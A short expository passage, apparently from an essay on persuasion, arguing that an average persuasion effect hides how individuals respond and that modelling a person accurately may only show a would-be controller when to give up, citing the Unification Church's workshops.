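An average effect is also a poor guide to how a particular person will respond. A shift of 16 points could mean that everyone moved 16 points, or that one person in five moved 80 and the rest didn't move at all. In the second case, the persuader would fail with most people, as the Unification Church's workshops did. Further attempts help only if some approach would work on the person. If none would, even the most accurate model of her could only help the controller decide to stop trying.
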